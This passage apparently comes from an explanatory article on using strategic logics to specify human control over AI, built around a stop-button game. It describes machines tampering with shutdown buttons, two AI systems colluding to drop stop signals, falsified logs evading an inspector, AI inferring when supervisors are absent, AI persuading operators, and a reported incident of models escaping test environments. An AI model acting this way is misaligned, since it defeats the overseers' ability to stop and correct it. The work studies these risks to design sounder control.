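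Even with faster algorithms, writing a model by hand takes work, and researchers have automated that step for two kinds of system. Lomuscio and colleagues describe compilers that translate security protocols and WS-BPEL, an industrial language for combining web services, into ISPL. The published checks on the translated models concern time and knowledge, but MCMAS also accepts ATL formulas for these models.

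## Can human control over AI be stated as an ability?

Strategic logics are well suited to specifying human control over an AI system, because such control concerns what people can do whatever the system does. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that also describes control as an ability, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require large developers to be technically able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. But "able to shut down" can mean several things, which the stop-button game helps to distinguish.

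### Candidate formulas

The table evaluates seven formulas in the state "run". The last column is for the modified game from the first section, where O's button does nothing once tampering has begun.

| Requirement | Formula | Original game | Modified game |
|---|---|---|---|
| O can stop the machine | ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F stopped | true | true |
| O can still stop it in every reachable state | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F stopped | false | false |
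| O can act so as to keep the ability | ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F stopped | true | true |
| O still has the ability after one more step, whatever anyone does | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F stopped | true | false |
| M cannot force harm | ¬⟨⟨M⟩⟩F harm | true | true |
| O can prevent harm | ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ¬harm | true | true |
| Harm is impossible | ¬⟨⟨O,M⟩⟩F harm | false | false |

The formula ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F stopped describes only O's power at the present moment, as the example of the language-model translator showed. Requiring the ability in every reachable state is much stricter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. In the game, "harm" is such a state. The stricter formula, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F stopped, means that no such state is reachable. It is false in the game because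 O can lose control by waiting twice. A designer could cover the "extremely costly" part of the definition with a budget, as in ⟨⟨Oᵇ⟩⟩F stopped.

In this game, the claim that O can keep the ability to stop the machine is equivalent to the claim that O has it, though it sounds stronger. If O follows a strategy for stopping the machine, O keeps the ability until the machine stops, and the machine then stays stopped. This equivalence holds in any perfect-information model where stopping is permanent. Pressing at once therefore satisfies both claims. A designer who wants O to keep control over a machine that does useful work has to add the second half of the supervision formula from strategy logic, which lets a well-behaved M run forever.

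Only the fourth formula distinguishes the two games. It measures how long O can be inattentive without losing control. In the original game O keeps control whatever the players do for one step, but not for two, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F stopped is false. In the modified game O can lose control after a single step. Someone comparing designs for a real stop button would probably learn more from this number of steps than from the other rows.

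"M cannot force harm" and "O can prevent harm" are equivalent here, but when agents choose simultaneously, the first can be true without the second, as in the earlier example of the inspector and the logs. If there are 100 logs and the inspector has time to read only one, the machine still cannot force an escape, but it escapes with probability 0.99 by falsifying a log at random. This system would satisfy a requirement that restricts only what M can force.

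Nor do any of the true formulas in the table imply that harm won't happen, since M and O can still cause it together.

### What a machine cannot do

*A Logic of Inability* gives the statement "coalition C cannot ensure φ at the next step" its own operator. The operator abbreviates ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ, so it adds no expressive power to coalition logic. Its purpose is to make explicit the laws of inability, some of which matter for safety requirements.

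If a coalition cannot ensure an outcome, no smaller coalition within it can. But a coalition may be able to ensure an outcome even when none of its smaller parts can. In the proof, two agents each choose between actions a and b, and an outcome occurs only if both choose a. Neither agent can ensure it alone, but the pair can.

Suppose the signal from O's button passes through a second AI system, L, which can forward or drop it. M cannot force harm alone because L may forward the signal, and L cannot force harm alone because M may never tamper. Together they can force harm, because M can tamper while L drops every signal, leaving O's button with no effect. Separate safety checks on M and L would both pass.

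Ten AI systems can form 1,023 coalitions. If all ten together cannot force harm, no smaller coalition can, so a designer only needs to check the full group. Adding an eleventh system requires a new check. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI agents collude in practice, but they noted that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way.

A positive claim about O is more robust. If ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ¬harm is true, then no coalition of the other agents in the model can force harm. The formula is false in the game with L, so checking O's ability would have revealed the problem that the separate checks on M and L miss.

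Splitting harm into kinds causes a similar problem. Suppose M can crash one of two servers, but a scheduler outside its control determines which. M can ensure that one of them crashes, but not that a particular one does. Showing that M cannot force any particular harm on a list therefore does not show that M cannot force at least one of them to occur. The reverse inference is valid. If M cannot ensure that at least one server crashes, it cannot ensure that a particular one does.

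An outcome is ruled out altogether only if the coalition of all agents, including O, cannot bring it about. *A Logic of Inability* therefore warns against treating a system's inability to force harm as a complete safety guarantee. The logic covers only one step and does not distinguish an agent that lacks an action from one that has it but doesn't know how to use it.

### Granting and revoking actions

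People often control an AI system by changing its permissions, whereas ATL evaluates a formula in a fixed model. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators that update the model by granting or revoking agents' actions. Each update consists of a condition, an action and a set of agents. It grants or revokes the action for those agents in every state where the condition is true, and the rest of the formula is then evaluated in the updated model.

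In one example, two robots carry an oxygen tank between a salon, a balcony and the room of a patient, Bob. The three places form a circle, and the tank moves only if both robots choose the same direction. One robot can only go left, so they have to carry the tank across the hot balcony. Granting that robot "right" lets them reach Bob in one step. Revoking "left" from the other robot until the tank arrives then rules out the detour.

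In the stop-button game, there are two ways to make harm impossible from "run" by revoking a single action:

- [run : tamper → {M}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬harm. M can no longer start to tamper.
- [tampering : wait → {O}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬harm. O can no longer wait once tampering has begun, so the machine stops.

Both formulas are true. The second update amounts to an automatic cut-off, which makes the system safe by taking a decision away from the human. A specification that mentions only harm does not distinguish the two updates, so a designer who cares about human control has to specify that control separately.

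Model checking for this logic still takes polynomial time on explicit models. However, it is NP-complete to decide whether some sequence of updates within a given size limit makes a goal true, for example whether withdrawing a few permissions would make harm impossible.

Under this semantics, if an update would leave an agent with no actions in some state, the agent keeps all its actions there. Revoking both "work" and "tamper" from M would therefore leave M free to tamper, so a modeller who wants to represent a disabled machine has to give it an idle action first.

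Permissions can also reveal information. Galimullin and colleagues assume that agents know which actions they have. In the version of their logic that models knowledge, an agent that is given an action only if some condition holds therefore learns whether the condition holds. If a company lets M use a tool only while a supervisor is on duty, M can tell from its access to the tool whether one is on duty.

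Galimullin and colleagues show that revoking actions can represent social laws, which are rules that forbid certain actions in certain states. The model removes forbidden actions, so it doesn't distinguish them from impossible ones. That distinction is crucial for an AI system that might break rules, because it could ignore a "no entry" sign on a door but couldn't get through a locked one.

### Who could have prevented the harm?

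Strategic ability can also be used to define blame. According to *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), a coalition is to blame for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. Under Xu's older definition, agents are responsible if their actions made the outcome unavoidable.

Suppose M tampers in "run", O waits twice, and harm follows. The 2018 definition covers a single round of play. In the last round, O could have prevented harm by pressing, while M's choice made no difference, so only O is to blame, even though M began the tampering. Extending the definition to the whole play gives a more sensible result. M could have prevented harm by always working, and O by pressing in time, so both are to blame. Xu's condition, extended in the same way, holds for neither of them alone, because tampering leads to harm only if O waits, and waiting leads to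 harm only if M tampers.

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) adds that, to be blamed, the coalition must have known how to prevent the outcome. For the blinded O, which cannot distinguish "run" from "tampering", the verdict depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is harm, O knew how to prevent it, because pressing works in both states. If the outcome is either harm or an early stop, O is not to blame, because it did not know which action would avoid both.

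Under these definitions, the more power a specification gives O to prevent harm, the more often O tends to be to blame when harm occurs, even if an AI system set off the events that led to it and O had only a moment to react. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility among agents by examining how the outcome would have changed if each had acted differently, taking their capabilities into account. It also studies agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur.

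### Ability and incentive

Research on corrigibility studies whether an AI system will let people correct it or shut it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states three conditions for a solution: people can safely turn the agent off with a shutdown mechanism, the agent tries neither to block nor to trigger that mechanism, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. Strategic logics can express the first condition as an ability of O, and the third as a claim about what the agent achieves when nobody stops it. The second concerns the agent's incentives, and a formula about abilities can guarantee that M won't block the mechanism only by requiring that M be unable to block it.

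*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is the standard model of such incentives. A robot R can switch itself off, take an action without waiting for human oversight, or propose the action to a human H and wait. If R waits, H either lets it proceed or switches it off. R aims to do what is best for H but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the action is worth 10 or −10 to H with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average. If H judges correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 5, so waiting is better whenever H is right more than half the time. If R is instead 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 10p − 1, so waiting is better only if H is right more than 90 per cent of the time. R's incentive to allow correction comes from its own uncertainty and H's reliability, the two assumptions behind the original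 analysis.

In this game, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false at the start because R can bypass H. But ⟨⟨R⟩⟩X ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off is true, because R can give H the power to switch R off. The off-switch game therefore models the case in which H lacks the ability to switch R off, and the question is whether R will choose to give H that ability.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) deliberately make the same choice. At each step, an AI system either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. Oversight takes place only if the AI asks and the human oversees, so they can bring it about together but neither can alone. Overman and Bayati exclude forced overrides to model situations where intervening by force is impractical or impossible. They prove that, under certain conditions on both sides' rewards, the human does not lose whenever the AI gains by acting more autonomously. In experiments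 with two language models on tool-use tasks, the arrangement reduced safety violations.

Giving O a better view of the game never removes any of O's abilities, because O can ignore the new information and follow its old strategy. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can reduce the AI's incentive to defer. A better control panel might therefore strengthen O's position if O can impose a stop, but weaken it if O depends on M's cooperation.

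Incentives also become harder to predict with several AI systems. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) calls a game with two AI agents corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium has both deferring to the human. Whether a game is corrigible depends on what the agents believe about their game and about the human's rationality. In some cases, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational.

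In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy a well-known list of five corrigibility criteria in every environment of a certain class. These environments contain a shutdown action, a way for the agent to tamper with its own reward, and catastrophic states that the reward wrongly counts as good. He instead proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to the human first and the ordinary task last.

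He also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent, so an agent that always accepts correction can still do more harm than good. His own proposal secures a benefit only if the human is vigilant, meaning that they switch the agent off whenever the available information favours doing so. Similarly, O's ability to press the button does not guarantee that O will press it.

Incentive results depend on M having roughly the goals the designer assumed. Ability results hold whatever M's goals are, but they depend on the model including everything M can do. When nobody can verify a system's goals, an ability that O can exercise even if M opposes it is the safer basis for control, provided O actually has that ability.

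### What the formulas leave out

In the stop-button game, O and M act at the same pace. If O could act only at every second step, M could tamper and cause harm before O's next turn, and O could be sure of preventing harm only by pressing the button immediately. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents may cause harm with no opportunity for humans to intervene. A modeller can represent the difference in speed by recording in each state whether it is O's turn to act, but needs a realistic estimate of how many actions M can take while a person reads an alert.

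Uniform strategies account for what O cannot see, and limits on strategy size account for rules too complex to follow, but neither accounts for inattention, as when an operator could see the warning but overlooks it. Overman and Bayati describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people start to rely too much on an AI system or it comes to make more decisions than they can review. Like the sleeping operator in the first section, these people still have the ability to stop the system.

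Stopping a system may also take several people. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, which the developer would then carry out. The two may be able to stop the model as a coalition even though the Secretary alone cannot. ATL assumes that such a coalition will coordinate, as with Hawke's two generals. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines the rules that coordination would require: who may interrupt a system, on what triggers, in what sequence, and who is liable for a wrongful stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that as AI spreads through infrastructure and institutions, people will also have to detect and locate the dangerous process before they can interrupt it. The model leaves out this work, since a single press is enough to make "stopped" true.

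M may also influence what O wants to do. In a strategic formula, O can choose any of its strategies, so O still counts as able to stop the machine even if M has persuaded it never to do so. *Human Control* (2023) deals with this by giving the AI one decision before the human's request and another after it. The AI can manipulate the human with the first and disobey with the second, and a well-behaved policy does neither. A modeller could instead treat persuasion as an action of M that removes "press" from O's options. A model checker could then detect the danger, but the model would treat a persuaded person, who may still change their mind, like one whose button is broken.

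An action that nobody thought of is the hardest omission to repair. Even the logic of granting and revoking assumes that all possible actions are specified in advance. It also assumes a fixed set of agents, but one of the five corrigibility criteria concerns new agents that an AI system might create. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI models had escaped test environments and broken into real organisations' systems (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). If the model of a test environment contains no action for reaching the outside, a checker will report that the agent cannot get out. A more cautious modeller would start with every command that the computer and its network accept, and remove an action only after establishing what blocks it.
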